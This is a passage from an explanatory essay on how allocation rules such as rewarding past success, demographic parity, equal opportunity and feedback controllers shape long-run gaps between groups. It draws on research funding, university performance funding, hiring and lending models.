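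Leaders also run into capacity limits, but the effect depends on what is limited. Suppose two identical groups, A and B, hold 55 and 45 grants at γ = 2, and a group's results stop rising once it holds 60 grants. A's share still goes from 69 per cent after two rounds to 79, 89 and 97 per cent in the next three. A's results stay flat, but B's fall as it loses grants, so the ratio of A's results to B's keeps growing. If A instead can't take on more than 60 grants, perhaps because it has no more staff to run projects, the split stops at 60 to 40.

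New entrants hold a leader back because they have no record to reward. If the council reserves a fifth of its grants for first-time applicants, who come equally from both groups, A's share at γ = 2 settles at about 89 per cent instead of 100. The council would have to reserve half its budget to bring the groups back to an even split.

Regression to the mean reduces the part of a lead that came from luck. If half the variation in laboratories' yearly results is chance, a laboratory that scores 20 points above average this year will on average score 10 above it next year. A lead that came entirely from luck should disappear by itself if the award has no effect on later results. In the Pólya urn, an early win permanently raises the chance of winning again, so the share has no fixed average to return to. Regression therefore limits the gap effectively only when funding has a weak effect on results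 or the council quickly discounts old awards.

### Staying with a winner or putting out fires

Radner and Rothschild (1975), in *On the allocation of effort*, compared rules for a manager who looks after several activities. In the simplest version, the manager attends to one activity at a time. That activity's performance tends to rise, while the performance of the others tends to fall. Under "putting out fires", a need-first rule, the manager always attends to the activity that is doing worst. Under "staying with a winner", the manager always attends to the one that is doing best.

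Suppose an activity gains an average of 5 points in a week when it gets attention and loses an average of 3 when it doesn't. A manager of two activities who puts out fires gives each about half the time in the long run, so both grow by (5 − 3)/2 = 1 point a week on average. In *Satisficing*, a lecture from the same period, Radner gives the general result that all activities grow at one common rate under this policy, if that rate is positive. A manager who stays with a winner gains 5 points a week on one activity and loses 3 on the other. If the neglected activity starts at 50, it reaches zero after about 17 weeks.

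Yet average growth is 1 point a week under both rules. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to gains and losses that vary with welfare, and its formulas give equal averages whenever gains and losses are constant and the same for everyone. The paper also proves that a manager who stays with a winner eventually settles on one activity for good, while every other activity declines without limit. Which activity the manager settles on can depend on chance.

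Staying with the activity that is ahead can produce more than attending to whichever is behind, but only if the leader is the one that gains more from attention. If attention adds 7 points to A and 5 to B, staying with A yields 4 points a week in total, attending to whichever is behind yields about 2.9, and staying with B yields 2. Rewarding past success means choosing the activity with the higher level, which may be B after a lucky start.

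Staying with a winner is easier to defend when the manager has too little time for all the activities. With three activities, each gets a third of the manager's time, and its performance falls by a third of a point a week. Radner says an activity survives if its performance never falls to zero, and reports that if any rule gives all the activities a chance of surviving, putting out fires does too. In this case no rule does, but staying with a winner would at least save one activity.

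Rewarding past success can also make sense when the decision-maker needs only one success. *Investment Tournaments* (Schwarz and Severinov, 2009) models someone who invests gradually in several alternatives and cares about their final values, like a student who learns several professions before choosing one. In a broad range of cases, the best policy is to invest everything in each period in whichever alternative currently looks most promising. A research council is in a different position because it benefits from the results of every laboratory it funds.

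### Paying universities for results

Even a rule that sometimes backs the wrong group could be worth having if it makes everyone work harder. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that paying workers by rank can be as efficient as paying them by output, as long as the workers don't mind risk. When abilities are known in advance to differ, Lazear and Rosen use handicaps, as in golf. Schwarz and Severinov add that rivals for a promotion work harder early on, when a lead will attract more of the employer's investment. In both cases the prospect of a gap motivates people, so removing the gap would reduce their effort.

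American states have tried this on a large scale through *performance-based funding*, which ties part of a public university or college's state money to results such as degrees awarded. SCORE (2025), a Tennessee education group that supports the policy, values it for rewarding student success and steering institutions towards state priorities. Tennessee began nearly 50 years ago. According to the *Performance-Based Funding Report* from SHEEO, the association of state higher education officials, states distributed 5.75 billion dollars this way to four-year institutions and 3.71 billion to two-year colleges in fiscal year 2025. This was 9 per cent of state operating money for four-year institutions and 13 per cent for two-year colleges, but the four-year share was 97 per cent in Tennessee and 95 per cent in Ohio.

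Favero and Rutherford (2019), in *Will the Tide Lift All Boats?*, put the incentive and the feedback into one equation. An institution's performance this year is

$$p_t = \theta\,(p_{t-1}-\bar p_{t-1}) + \tau + u_t,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average across institutions and $u_t$ covers everything unrelated to the policy. The incentive effect τ (tau) raises everyone equally. The feedback effect θ (theta) is the strength of the funding rule multiplied by the effect of money on performance, much like γ = a × b. Below θ = 1 the gap levels off. An institution with a permanent advantage of one point ends up 1/(1 − θ) points above average, which is two points at θ = 0.5 and four at θ = 0.75.

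Weak institutions lose under the policy unless the incentive effect is large enough to offset the harm. Favero and Rutherford simulated 50 institutions over ten years. Without the policy, the institution at the 5th percentile scored −1.61. With θ = 0.5 and no incentive effect, it scored −1.85. Adding an incentive effect of 0.25 raised its score to −1.60, so the weakest were no worse off than without the policy and everyone else gained. At θ = 0.75, it scored −1.93 even with an incentive effect of 0.5.

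The evidence for a large τ is poor. The Education Commission of the States' *Paying for College*, a 2024 review of research, reports modest or no effects on institutions' outcomes and notes that some institutions became more selective to admit students who were likelier to graduate. Favero and Rutherford's data on 520 public four-year institutions from 1993 to 2013 gave mixed results. Some policies appeared to raise average degree production. Policies that determined part of the base budget, instead of adding a bonus, were associated with a wider spread in degree production but a narrower one in graduation rates. There were also signs that selective institutions gained more. Favero and Rutherford recognise that raising retention from 89 to 90 per cent is probably harder than raising it from 50 to 51, which would limit the gap, but they think well-funded institutions are better equipped to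 keep their results up.

*The Unequal Impacts of Performance-Based Funding on Institutional Resources in Higher Education* (Ortagus, Kelchen and colleagues, 2021) compared institutions with and without performance-based funding from 1997 to 2019. For four-year universities as a whole, adopting a policy made no detectable difference to state funding. But when at least 10 per cent of state money depended on performance, funding per student fell at minority-serving universities, including historically Black ones, though not at Hispanic-serving universities or those with many low-income students. Community colleges gained funding when less than 10 per cent depended on performance, and most of that gain went to colleges that were not minority-serving.

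Similarly, *A National Analysis of the Impact of Performance-Based Funding on Completion Outcomes* (2023) finds that high-stakes policies lowered the number of bachelor's degrees earned by students from racial minorities and raised the number earned by white students. A modest average effect can therefore hide losses for some groups that are offset by gains for others.

Supporters can reply that these problems come from poor design. Ortagus and colleagues found no statistically significant loss at universities with many minority students when the formula paid extra for graduating them, and the 2023 study found that adult students earned more degrees where the formula rewarded those degrees. MDRC's *Four Lessons on Using Outcomes-Based Funding to Improve College Completion Rates* recommends such premiums to protect access, though it says the research is at an early stage. But a study summarised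 in InformEd States' *The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design on College Access and Selectivity* found that premiums were not enough to raise enrolment among the students they targeted.

The newest official proposal, the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *University Performance-Based Funding Report* (2026), includes several of these protections. It recommends a formula that pays a set rate for each result, with results averaged over three years. About 60 per cent of the money would reward degrees and 40 per cent students' progress towards them, with extra weight for low-income students, adult learners and those who need academic support. The committee wants the new money to supplement base funding, and the board warns that some universities would face significant shortfalls if the state paid for the formula by abolishing an existing grant. A set rate also weakens competition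 between universities, because one university's extra graduates don't reduce another's funding unless the legislature fixes the total.

### Never favouring the worse candidate

Some people would defend rewarding merit even if it produced nothing extra, because they think it wrong to pass over a better candidate for a worse one. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, turned this principle into a definition for repeated choice. In each round a lender, for example, chooses among applicants from k groups and sees the result only for the one it picks. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of choosing applicant i in a given round, and $\mu_i$ that applicant's true expected result. The lender is fair if, with high probability, in every round and for every pair of applicants,

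$$\pi_i > \pi_j \quad\text{only if}\quad \mu_i > \mu_j.$$

Groups may still receive unequal amounts. If fewer applicants from one group can repay, that group may get fewer loans, but the lender must never prefer a less creditworthy applicant from another group to a more creditworthy one from this group. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), a follow-up, shows that a chooser can meet a standard of this kind without knowing anyone's group.

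A lender who knew every $\mu$ could satisfy the definition by always choosing the best applicant. The definition lowers the lender's returns while the lender is still learning, because two applicants must have the same chance until the evidence shows that one is better. In Joseph and colleagues' method for the simplest case, where each group has one fixed average, the lender keeps a margin of error around each group's estimated average and treats groups equally while their margins overlap. If A's margin overlaps with B's and B's with C's, all three groups must have equal chances, even when A is clearly better than C.

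With k groups, an unconstrained learner starts to do well after a number of rounds roughly proportional to k, but any fair learner may need about k³ rounds. For ten groups, ignoring constant factors, that means 1,000 rounds instead of ten. In the hardest cases, neighbouring groups differ by only about 1/k, so the lender needs around k² observations of each group to tell them apart, and it has to spread its choices over all k groups while it collects them.

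Telling even two groups apart can take years. If 60 per cent of A's projects succeed and 50 per cent of B's, the usual 95 per cent margins of error stop overlapping only after about 380 grants to each group. A council that gives each group 50 grants a year would have to treat them equally for more than seven years. This standard therefore rules out much of what history-based rules do in practice, such as moving money towards A after one good year, when the council can't yet distinguish the difference from luck.

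### When earlier awards produced the merit

The main objection to this view is that merit partly results from earlier awards. A's laboratories may be better today because the council paid for their equipment ten years ago. Linda Darling-Hammond, whom Favero and Rutherford quote, made this point about sanctions on schools with low test scores. She said the sanctions penalise "already disadvantaged students twice over", first with inadequate schools and then for the results.

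Defenders of rewarding past success usually reply that a council can spend only this year's money, and a well-equipped laboratory will do more with it, whoever paid for the equipment. They can add that merit-based selection doesn't have to entrench an advantage. In the symmetric model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, college itself creates merit, but groups still return to parity on average.

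That reply works only if the council measures what the next grant would add. Suppose each group produces 10√x results from x grants, and A has 55 grants while B has 45. A has more results, 74 against 67, but B has more per grant, 1.49 against 1.35, and the next grant would add more in B. Comparing results per grant instead of totals gives the right answer, as long as old grants have no lasting effect. If A still uses a microscope from an earlier grant, its results per grant are higher, and the council can't tell from this year's figures how much is due to the microscope and how much to talent. It doesn't need to know to get the most results this year, but it does to get the most over ten years, because a grant to B could buy B a microscope as well.

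Joseph and colleagues' definition deals with part of the problem. It lets the same evidence count differently in different groups, so a test score can carry less weight for applicants from wealthy families who hire tutors. But it corrects only how the score is interpreted, so an applicant still has more merit under the definition if tutoring has made them more likely to succeed at college.

*Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) goes further and proposes ranking candidates against others from their own group, which on average gives the groups equal selection rates. A laboratory at the 90th percentile of group B would then beat one at the 85th percentile of group A, even if the laboratory from group A would produce more. That choice would be unfair under Joseph and colleagues' definition.

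## The view that equal treatment in every round is enough

If a council must fund both groups at the same rate every year, A gains nothing from having done well last year. In the share model, demographic parity sets γ to zero, so with equal numbers of applicants the next split is 50 to 50 whatever the last one was. The allocation gap closes at once, and supporters of a per-round constraint expect the condition gap to follow. They also like the rule because an auditor can check it from the acceptance figures and nobody has to predict what a grant will do in ten years' time.

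Equal treatment can also mean holding everyone to the same standard, which usually produces unequal rates. Whether equal rates or a shared standard closes the condition gap depends on the model.

### A loop that parity breaks

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, built a model in which flawless selection shuts one group out and demographic parity prevents it. An institution has n places. Everyone has a score, and the n people with the highest scores are the ones who will succeed. Scores in each group follow an exponential distribution, with many low scores and a few high ones, so the fraction of a group with mean score μ that clears a cut-off θ is

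$$P = e^{-\theta/\mu}.$$

The institution sets one cut-off that exactly fills its places. Between rounds, a group's mean falls by a fraction δ and rises with the fraction of its members who got a place:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\mu_t + g\,P_t.$$

In lending, the score is the ability to repay. Living costs lower it, and a loan raises it by giving the borrower, and so the group, more money to work with.

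In the paper's example, A has 200 people and B has 100, there are 50 places, δ is 0.5 and g is 5. If A starts with a mean of 2 and B with a mean of 1, a cut-off of 2.99 fills the places, and 22.5 per cent of A and 5.1 per cent of B score above it. A's next mean is 0.5 × 2 + 5 × 0.225 = 2.12, and B's is 0.5 × 1 + 5 × 0.051 = 0.75. Under demographic parity, the institution takes the top sixth of each group instead. A's next mean is then 0.5 × 2 + 5 × 1/6 = 1.83, and B's is 0.5 × 1 + 5 × 1/6 = 1.33.

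| Round | A's and B's means, one cut-off | B's places, one cut-off | A's and B's means, parity | People selected from outside the top 50, parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 and 1.00 | 5.1 | 2.00 and 1.00 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 2.12 and 0.75 | 1.8 | 1.83 and 1.33 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 2.27 and 0.47 | 0.1 | 1.75 and 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.38 and 0.24 | 0.0 | 1.71 and 1.58 | 1.5 |
| Long run | 2.50 and 0 | 0 | 1.67 and 1.67 | 0 |

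With a single cut-off, B ends up with a mean of zero and no places, and this state is stable. In every round, the institution picks exactly the people who will succeed and ignores their group, so it always satisfies equal opportunity.

With parity, the only fixed point is a mean of 1.67 for both groups, and it is stable. The gap between the groups halves every round. Parity is less accurate at first, when nearly a quarter of the places go to people outside the top 50. These errors disappear as the groups converge, because the top 50 eventually include a sixth of each group anyway.

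Equality is also a fixed point with one cut-off, but Paaßen and colleagues show that it is unstable if the institution selects less than 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the population. If we ignore what people carry over between rounds, the feedback strength γ near equality is the natural logarithm of the number of applicants per place. This makes γ about 1.8 with six applicants per place and about 0.7 with two. With two, a small gap would close without any constraint, although a group that started far enough behind could still lose everything.

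The result depends heavily on the assumption that a place adds the same amount to a group's mean whoever gets it. Selecting someone from outside the top 50 therefore does not harm that person or their group. The population's average score is 1.67 in every row of the table, with or without parity, so parity only moves points from A to B. Paaßen and colleagues say that the model is not necessarily realistic, and offer it as proof that a perfect classifier can sustain inequality in some contexts.

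Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reach a similar conclusion with a narrower constraint. Firms must meet parity only when they admit workers to a temporary labour market, and can hire whom they like for permanent jobs. Each worker's reputation affects how firms see the whole group, so the disadvantaged group's standing rises and the constraint need not be permanent.

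### When employers expect less of one group

People in Paaßen and colleagues' model make no decisions. In an older economic model, workers decide whether to become qualified, and a quota can discourage them. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, consider two groups of workers, W and B, who find it equally costly to acquire a skill. Employers want to promote only skilled workers, but they see just a worker's group and an imperfect test result. A worker acquires the skill if it costs less than

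$$\omega \times \big[\Pr(\text{promoted} \mid \text{skilled}) - \Pr(\text{promoted} \mid \text{unskilled})\big],$$

where ω (omega) is the value of the better job. Employers who expect few B workers to be skilled set them a higher standard. If that makes the skill less worthwhile, fewer B workers acquire it, and the employers turn out to be right.

In one of Coate and Loury's examples, only skilled workers can pass the test and only unskilled workers can fail it, but 30 per cent of skilled and 20 per cent of unskilled workers get an unclear result. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose ω is 0.7, and an employer gains 2 by promoting a skilled worker and loses 3 by promoting an unskilled one. The employer then promotes workers with unclear results only if at least half of their group is skilled.

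Employers who think well of W promote every skilled W worker and 20 per cent of the unskilled ones. The skill therefore raises a W worker's chance of promotion by 80 percentage points, which is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 56 per cent of W workers acquire it. Employers who think badly of B promote only the B workers who pass. The skill then raises a B worker's chance of promotion by 70 points, which is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49 per cent acquire it. The employers' beliefs about both groups are now correct. A single employer can't change this by treating B better, because workers decide whether to acquire the skill before they know which employer they will meet.

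Now the government requires employers to promote both groups at the same rate. The rate has been 65 per cent for W and 34 per cent for B. If B makes up only 5 per cent of the workforce, employers do best by keeping W's rate unchanged and promoting more of B. Promoting the B workers with unclear results raises B's rate to 59 per cent. To reach 65 per cent, employers must also promote about 14 per cent of the B workers who failed.

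Accepting unclear results increases the advantage of being skilled from 70 to 80 points, but promoting people who failed cuts it to 69. Fewer B workers then acquire the skill, so employers have to promote more of those who fail, which weakens the incentive again. Coate and Loury call the end state a patronising equilibrium.

A less valuable job can give the opposite result. Suppose ω is 0.6 and employers gain 9 from promoting a skilled worker and lose 10 from promoting an unskilled one.

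| | ω = 0.7 | ω = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| W workers who are skilled | 56% | 48% |
| B workers who are skilled before the quota | 49% | 42% |
| Failing B workers promoted at first | 14% | 10% |
| Advantage of being skilled for B, before and just after the quota | 70 and 69 points | 70 and 72 points |
| B workers who are skilled in the long run | 44% | 48% |

In the first case, the quota makes a negative belief about B more accurate than before. In the second, it dispels the false belief, and the groups end up equally skilled. The outcomes differ because more W workers become skilled when the job is more valuable, so employers have a larger gap to close and fewer skilled B workers, relative to W, to close it with.

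Coate and Loury prove that a quota works if raising the standard for a group always lowers the fraction of that group who get promoted. That condition can fail when a higher standard leads many more people to acquire the skill. As a rough rule, they expect quotas to work if the test reveals little about skill, or if the skill is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest.

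Holding everyone to the same standard would work in this model because the groups differ only in what employers expect of them. If employers had to treat equal test results equally, both groups would have the same incentive and the false belief would disappear. Coate and Loury set this policy aside because a regulator rarely sees everything an employer sees. In Paaßen and colleagues' model, by contrast, group B's scores are already lower when the institution chooses, and a common standard keeps them low.

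Coate and Loury's preferred remedy is to pay B workers who reach the better job, since this makes the skill more attractive at any standard that gives them some chance of promotion. Large payments to employers for promoting B workers can backfire in the same way as a quota. However, payments to employers worked in the laboratory experiment that Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) report in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*. They first led participants who played firms to discriminate against one group of workers, then paid the firms to hire from it. The subsidies varied in size and length, but all of them practically eliminated the discrimination. This makes the patronising outcome look less likely than the theory alone suggests, though a laboratory game leaves out the years it takes to acquire a real skill.

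### Raising one group or lowering the other

In the example with a quota, employers complied by promoting more people from B, because B was small. They could also have complied by promoting fewer people from W. *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) shows that the outcome depends heavily on this choice.

Their institution knows who is qualified and has no limit on places, so without a constraint it accepts every qualified person and nobody else. Suppose 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B are qualified. To meet demographic parity, the institution can either turn away a third of A's qualified applicants, accepting 40 per cent of each group, or accept a third of B's unqualified applicants, accepting 60 per cent of each. It chooses the option that loses it less. If the groups are the same size, it accepts unqualified people only when it loses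 less on each one than it gains on a qualified person. If B is a tenth of the population, the institution accepts them even when it loses up to nine times as much on each one as it gains on a qualified person.

The fraction π of a group that is qualified then changes according to

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t f_1 + (1-\pi_t) f_0,$$

where $f_1$ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and $f_0$ the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both chances depend on how many qualified and unqualified people from the group the institution accepted, and they respond in the same way in both groups.

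Suppose that, without a constraint, a group rises to 80 per cent qualified if it starts above half and falls to 20 per cent if it starts below. A starts above half and ends at 80 per cent, while B starts below and ends at 20. If qualified members of A are turned away to achieve parity, B still falls to 20 per cent, and A falls to 20 per cent too. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that this form of parity leads to equality under fairly general conditions, provided that unqualified people are never more likely than qualified ones to be qualified next time. But the population never ends up more qualified than it would have been without the constraint, and it may end up less so.

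A still moves towards 80 per cent when unqualified members of B are accepted, so if the groups become equal, B has gained. But equality isn't guaranteed, because the extra places might train people or might reduce their motivation to qualify, as in Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium. In some cases, the groups would have become equal without a constraint, and this form of parity keeps them unequal.

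Mouzannar and colleagues cite one real gap that closed while both groups rose. In 1967, 13 per cent of American men aged 25 and over had a bachelor's degree, compared with 8 per cent of women. By 2015, the figures were 32 per cent for men and 33 per cent for women. Reported causes include Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, and the end of quotas that had kept women out. This is better evidence for removing unequal standards than for imposing equal rates, though much else changed for women over those 48 years.

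### One rule for groups with different scores

Coate and Loury assume that the test works equally well for both groups. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, drop that assumption. Their institution looks at people's features, such as test scores or a CV, and updates its selection rule every round to get the largest benefit from the current population. People observe how the rule has treated their group, and they become qualified if

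$$w\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) > C.$$

Here w is the reward for being selected and C is the cost of becoming qualified. TPR, the true positive rate, is the fraction of the group's qualified members whom the rule accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the fraction of its unqualified members whom the rule accepts.

If some rule can classify everyone correctly, the bracket equals one for every group. Liu and colleagues prove that there is then only one equilibrium in which anyone becomes qualified. In that equilibrium, both groups reach the highest qualification rate that the reward can produce, even without a fairness constraint on the institution.

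The outcome changes if the same score means different things in different groups. Suppose qualified people score above 50 in group A but above 70 in group B, and scores are spread evenly within each category. The groups are the same size, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and w is 0.5. The gain from a correct acceptance equals the loss from a wrong one.

With a cut-off of 50, the institution judges A perfectly, and half of A becomes qualified. But it also accepts the unqualified members of B who score between 50 and 70. Since members of B can get in without the qualification, only 36 per cent of them acquire it. With a cut-off of 70, the institution judges B perfectly, and half of B becomes qualified. But it rejects the qualified members of A who score between 50 and 70, and the qualified share of A drops to 30 per cent.

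Both cut-offs are stable, because each produces a population in which it is the more profitable one. When the cut-off is 50, the people scoring between 50 and 70 include qualified people equal to 20 per cent of A and unqualified people equal to 18 per cent of B, so the institution keeps accepting them. When it is 70, the same range includes qualified people equal to only 12 per cent of A and unqualified people equal to 14 per cent of B, so the institution keeps rejecting them. A third equilibrium lies between the two, but small errors push the process away from it. An article from Microsoft Research describes a similar spiral with SAT scores, in which a university raises its threshold from 1400 to 1500 after fewer students from the lower-scoring group invest in their studies.

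The institution could use a cut-off of 50 for A and 70 for B. Half of each group would then become qualified, and the institution would accept exactly those people. This satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity without reducing accuracy. But the institution would accept an applicant from A with a score of 60 and reject one from B with the same score, which many people would not call equal treatment.

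Separate rules for each group are less reliable when scores predict imperfectly within each group. Liu and colleagues simulated lending with the score distributions of about 300,000 Americans, in which the scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted overlapped considerably. In one simulation, separate rules raised the long-run qualification rates of the white and Asian groups and lowered those of the Black and Hispanic groups, all by less than three percentage points. With other assumptions about costs, the effects were much larger and depended on where a group started. A lender with a separate rule for a group with few qualified members may set a harsher standard than it would under a single rule for everyone, which discourages the group further. Liu and colleagues used real scores but assumed how people respond to the rule, and they warn against reading the simulations as policy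 advice.

### What parity depends on

Parity can bring the groups' conditions together only if equal treatment has equal effects on them. In Paaßen and colleagues' example, if a place added only half as much to B's scores as to A's, B's mean would settle at 0.83 under parity and A's at 1.67. Parity would still save B from exclusion, but the gap would be permanent. Coate and Loury find that a modest quota can even widen the skill gap when B's workers face higher costs of acquiring skill, perhaps because of poorer schools. This can happen even if employers have no false beliefs, provided standards are already low enough that lowering them further discourages investment. For parity to close the gap, the groups must be equally able to use the opportunity, which equal natural talent doesn't guarantee.

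Selection must also help the people selected. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a "leg-up" effect, in which acceptance gives people resources or encouragement, from a "lack of motivation" effect, in which accepted people see less need to stay qualified. The same fairness constraint can narrow the gap or widen it, depending on which effect is stronger and on how well features indicate qualification in each group. Research grants and college places plausibly give a leg-up, but a loan that the borrower can't repay does not. In the lending model of *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), parity can leave a group worse off.

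Accurate assessment matters because it lets people see that qualifications are rewarded. With perfect accuracy, the false beliefs in Coate and Loury's model and the unequal equilibria in Liu and colleagues' model cannot persist. But Coate and Loury show that under a quota, a highly accurate but imperfect test can make the patronising outcome worse. Employers then know that almost everyone who fails is unskilled, and the quota makes them promote some of those people anyway.

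Even when all three conditions hold, chance keeps reopening gaps, as in the admissions model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*. A constraint that applies in every round can correct them as they appear, but only while it stays in force.

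## The view that the long-run condition of the groups must be steered

A lender can approve two groups at the same rate every year while one of them sinks further into debt. Some people conclude that per-round constraints have the wrong target. They would judge an allocation rule by how it changes the gap between the groups' conditions over the years, and change the rule if the gap doesn't close. Parity does break the loop in some models, such as Paaßen and colleagues', where a place benefits whoever gets it, but a loan can leave the borrower worse off.

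### Loans that hurt the borrower

The best-known example comes from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues. A borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If ρ (rho) is the borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change in score is

$$75\rho - 150(1-\rho) = 225\rho - 150,$$

which is positive only if ρ is above 2/3. The lender gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when one defaults, so its expected profit is

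$$\rho - 4(1-\rho) = 5\rho - 4,$$

which is positive only if ρ is above 4/5.

An applicant with a 75 per cent chance of repaying falls between the two thresholds. A loan would raise that person's score by about 19 points on average, but the lender refuses because it expects to lose 0.25. The lender refuses everyone between 67 and 80 per cent, although these borrowers would gain on average from a loan. Below 67 per cent, a loan is bad for both sides. The model assumes that the lender's threshold is always the higher one, because a bank loses the whole sum in a default and earns only interest on a repaid loan. A lender who maximises profit therefore never lowers a group's average score.

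A constraint can push the lender past the point where loans help. Suppose group A has 900 applicants, of whom 80 per cent have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and the rest a 60 per cent chance. Group B has 100 applicants in five equal bands. The table adds the bands one at a time, starting with the safest.

| Share of B that gets loans | Chance of repaying in the last band added | Change in B's average score | Lender's profit from B |
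|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 | 10 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.25 | 5 |
| 60% | 60% | +11.25 | −15 |
| 80% | 30% | −5.25 | −65 |
| 100% | 10% | −30.75 | −135 |

Without a constraint, the lender lends to 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. Under demographic parity, because B is small, the lender complies by raising B's rate to 80 per cent, as in Mouzannar and colleagues' model. B's average score then falls by 5.25 points, whereas it would have risen by 10.5 without the constraint.

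Equal opportunity works better in this case. To reach the same fraction of the people who would repay in each group, the lender serves 60 per cent of B and about 79 per cent of A, and B's average rises by 11.25. The best rate for B is 40 per cent. If the groups were the same size, demographic parity would happen to produce that rate, because above 40 per cent each extra loan in B would lose more than an extra loan in A would earn. Parity's effect on B therefore depends on the size of A, which is unrelated to what B needs.

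Liu, Dean and colleagues tested the model on American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, but equal opportunity and unconstrained lending did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the policies lowered it. Such a lender wants at least a 91 per cent chance of repayment, so it refuses many more people whom a loan would help, and demographic parity leads it to lend to some of them.

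Equal opportunity can err in the other direction and give B fewer loans than an unconstrained lender would. This can happen when B is very unequal internally. If most of the people in B who would repay are well above the lender's cutoff, the lender lends to a larger fraction of them than of those in A who would repay, and equalising the two fractions can mean cutting B's loans.

Two features of real lending make constraints look better than they do in this example. If the lender underestimates B's scores, it lends B too little, and a constraint that raises B's rate partly corrects the mistake. Refusal may also harm applicants, but the model leaves a refused applicant's score unchanged, so someone whom every bank turns away for ten years appears no worse off, except relative to people who got loans.

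### Alike in everything except the starting point

Even when opportunities do no harm, treating everyone by the same standard can preserve a gap forever. Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, describe a bank that serves isolated communities. The communities differ only in size and in the share of residents who are qualified, meaning that they would repay a loan. Residents decide whether to become qualified by copying neighbours who seem to be doing well. A community's qualified share s then follows the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing strategies:

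$$s_{t+1} = \frac{s_t W_1}{s_t W_1 + (1-s_t)W_0}.$$

W₁ is the average success of qualified people and W₀ that of unqualified people. Because the bank applies one score cutoff to everybody, W₁ and W₀ are the same in every community. Written as odds, the equation becomes

$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \frac{W_1}{W_0}\cdot\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}.$$

Every community's odds are therefore multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between two communities' odds never changes. Suppose two communities of equal size start at 60 and 30 per cent qualified, and becoming qualified is worthwhile until the overall rate reaches 55 per cent. The odds in both communities grow by a factor of 1.56 in total, and the process stops at 70 and 40 per cent, with the gap still at 30 points. An initial difference persists for the same reason as in the share model at γ = 1.

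The bank's single cutoff satisfies equal opportunity in every round, but the gap between the groups remains. Demographic parity doesn't help either. In Raab and Liu's simulation, it leads to a patronising equilibrium like Coate and Loury's, in which few members of the weaker group qualify.

Raab and Liu's remedy is a feedback controller, a rule that measures the current gap and moves each group's cutoff in proportion to it. In their simulation, qualified people score 1 on average and unqualified people −1. With the communities at 70 and 40 per cent, the controller lowers the cutoff for the stronger community by about 0.07 and raises it for the weaker one by about 0.06. As the gap closes, the adjustments shrink to zero.

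A stricter cutoff for the weaker community helps it near this equilibrium because it makes becoming qualified more worthwhile, so more people do so. Raab and Liu add that the bank could combine this adjustment with a lower cutoff for everyone, so that nobody loses a loan they would have received under the common rule.

A regulator might not need a controller. If the bank chose the most profitable cutoff for each community separately, both communities would move towards the same equilibrium on their own. But this would treat equally qualified people from the two communities less equally than the controller does. Raab and Liu think their weakest assumption is that the communities are completely isolated. They suspect that even a little copying between the communities would close the gap under a common cutoff.

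### Lenders who plan ahead

One might hope that a lender with a long horizon would invest in the weaker group without being told to. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, find that it may do the opposite. In their model, the repayment chances within a group follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The group's average chance μ changes according to

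$$\mu_{t+1} = \beta\, p\, \mu_{+} + \nu(1-p),$$

where p is the fraction of the group that gets loans and μ₊ is the average repayment chance of those people. Setting β slightly below 1 makes defaults hurt more than repayments help. People without loans pull the average towards a low level ν (nu), so refusal does damage here.

A lender who cares only about this year's profit uses the same cutoff for both groups, and the groups converge from any starting point. A lender who also values future profits accepts temporary losses to bring a group up to a profitable level, but only if the group is close enough to that level to repay the investment. Otherwise the lender gives up on the group, and its members face a higher cutoff than members of the better-off group.

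In one example, groups that start with an average repayment chance of at least 76 per cent end at 97.6 per cent, and all others end at 61.7 per cent. These figures may not be exact, because with the example's values of 0.99 for β and 0.2 for ν, a group at 97.6 per cent would fall to 97.1 per cent or less in the next round.

Williams and Kolter's other main result weakens the case for steering. If the far-sighted lender has to meet demographic parity or equal opportunity, or use one cutoff for everyone, the groups always converge unless the interest rate is extremely high (above 395 per cent with the values above). In a simulation based on American credit scores, equal opportunity improved both groups. Demographic parity at first lowered the white group's repayment chances, but eventually left both groups better off than the white group had been at the start. First-round harm, as in Liu, Dean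 and colleagues' model, can therefore be temporary.

In the same simulation, however, a single cutoff brought the groups together by making both worse off. If the lender is worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in one group than in the other, the constraints bring the groups together only by coincidence.

### Equal exposure and unequal networks

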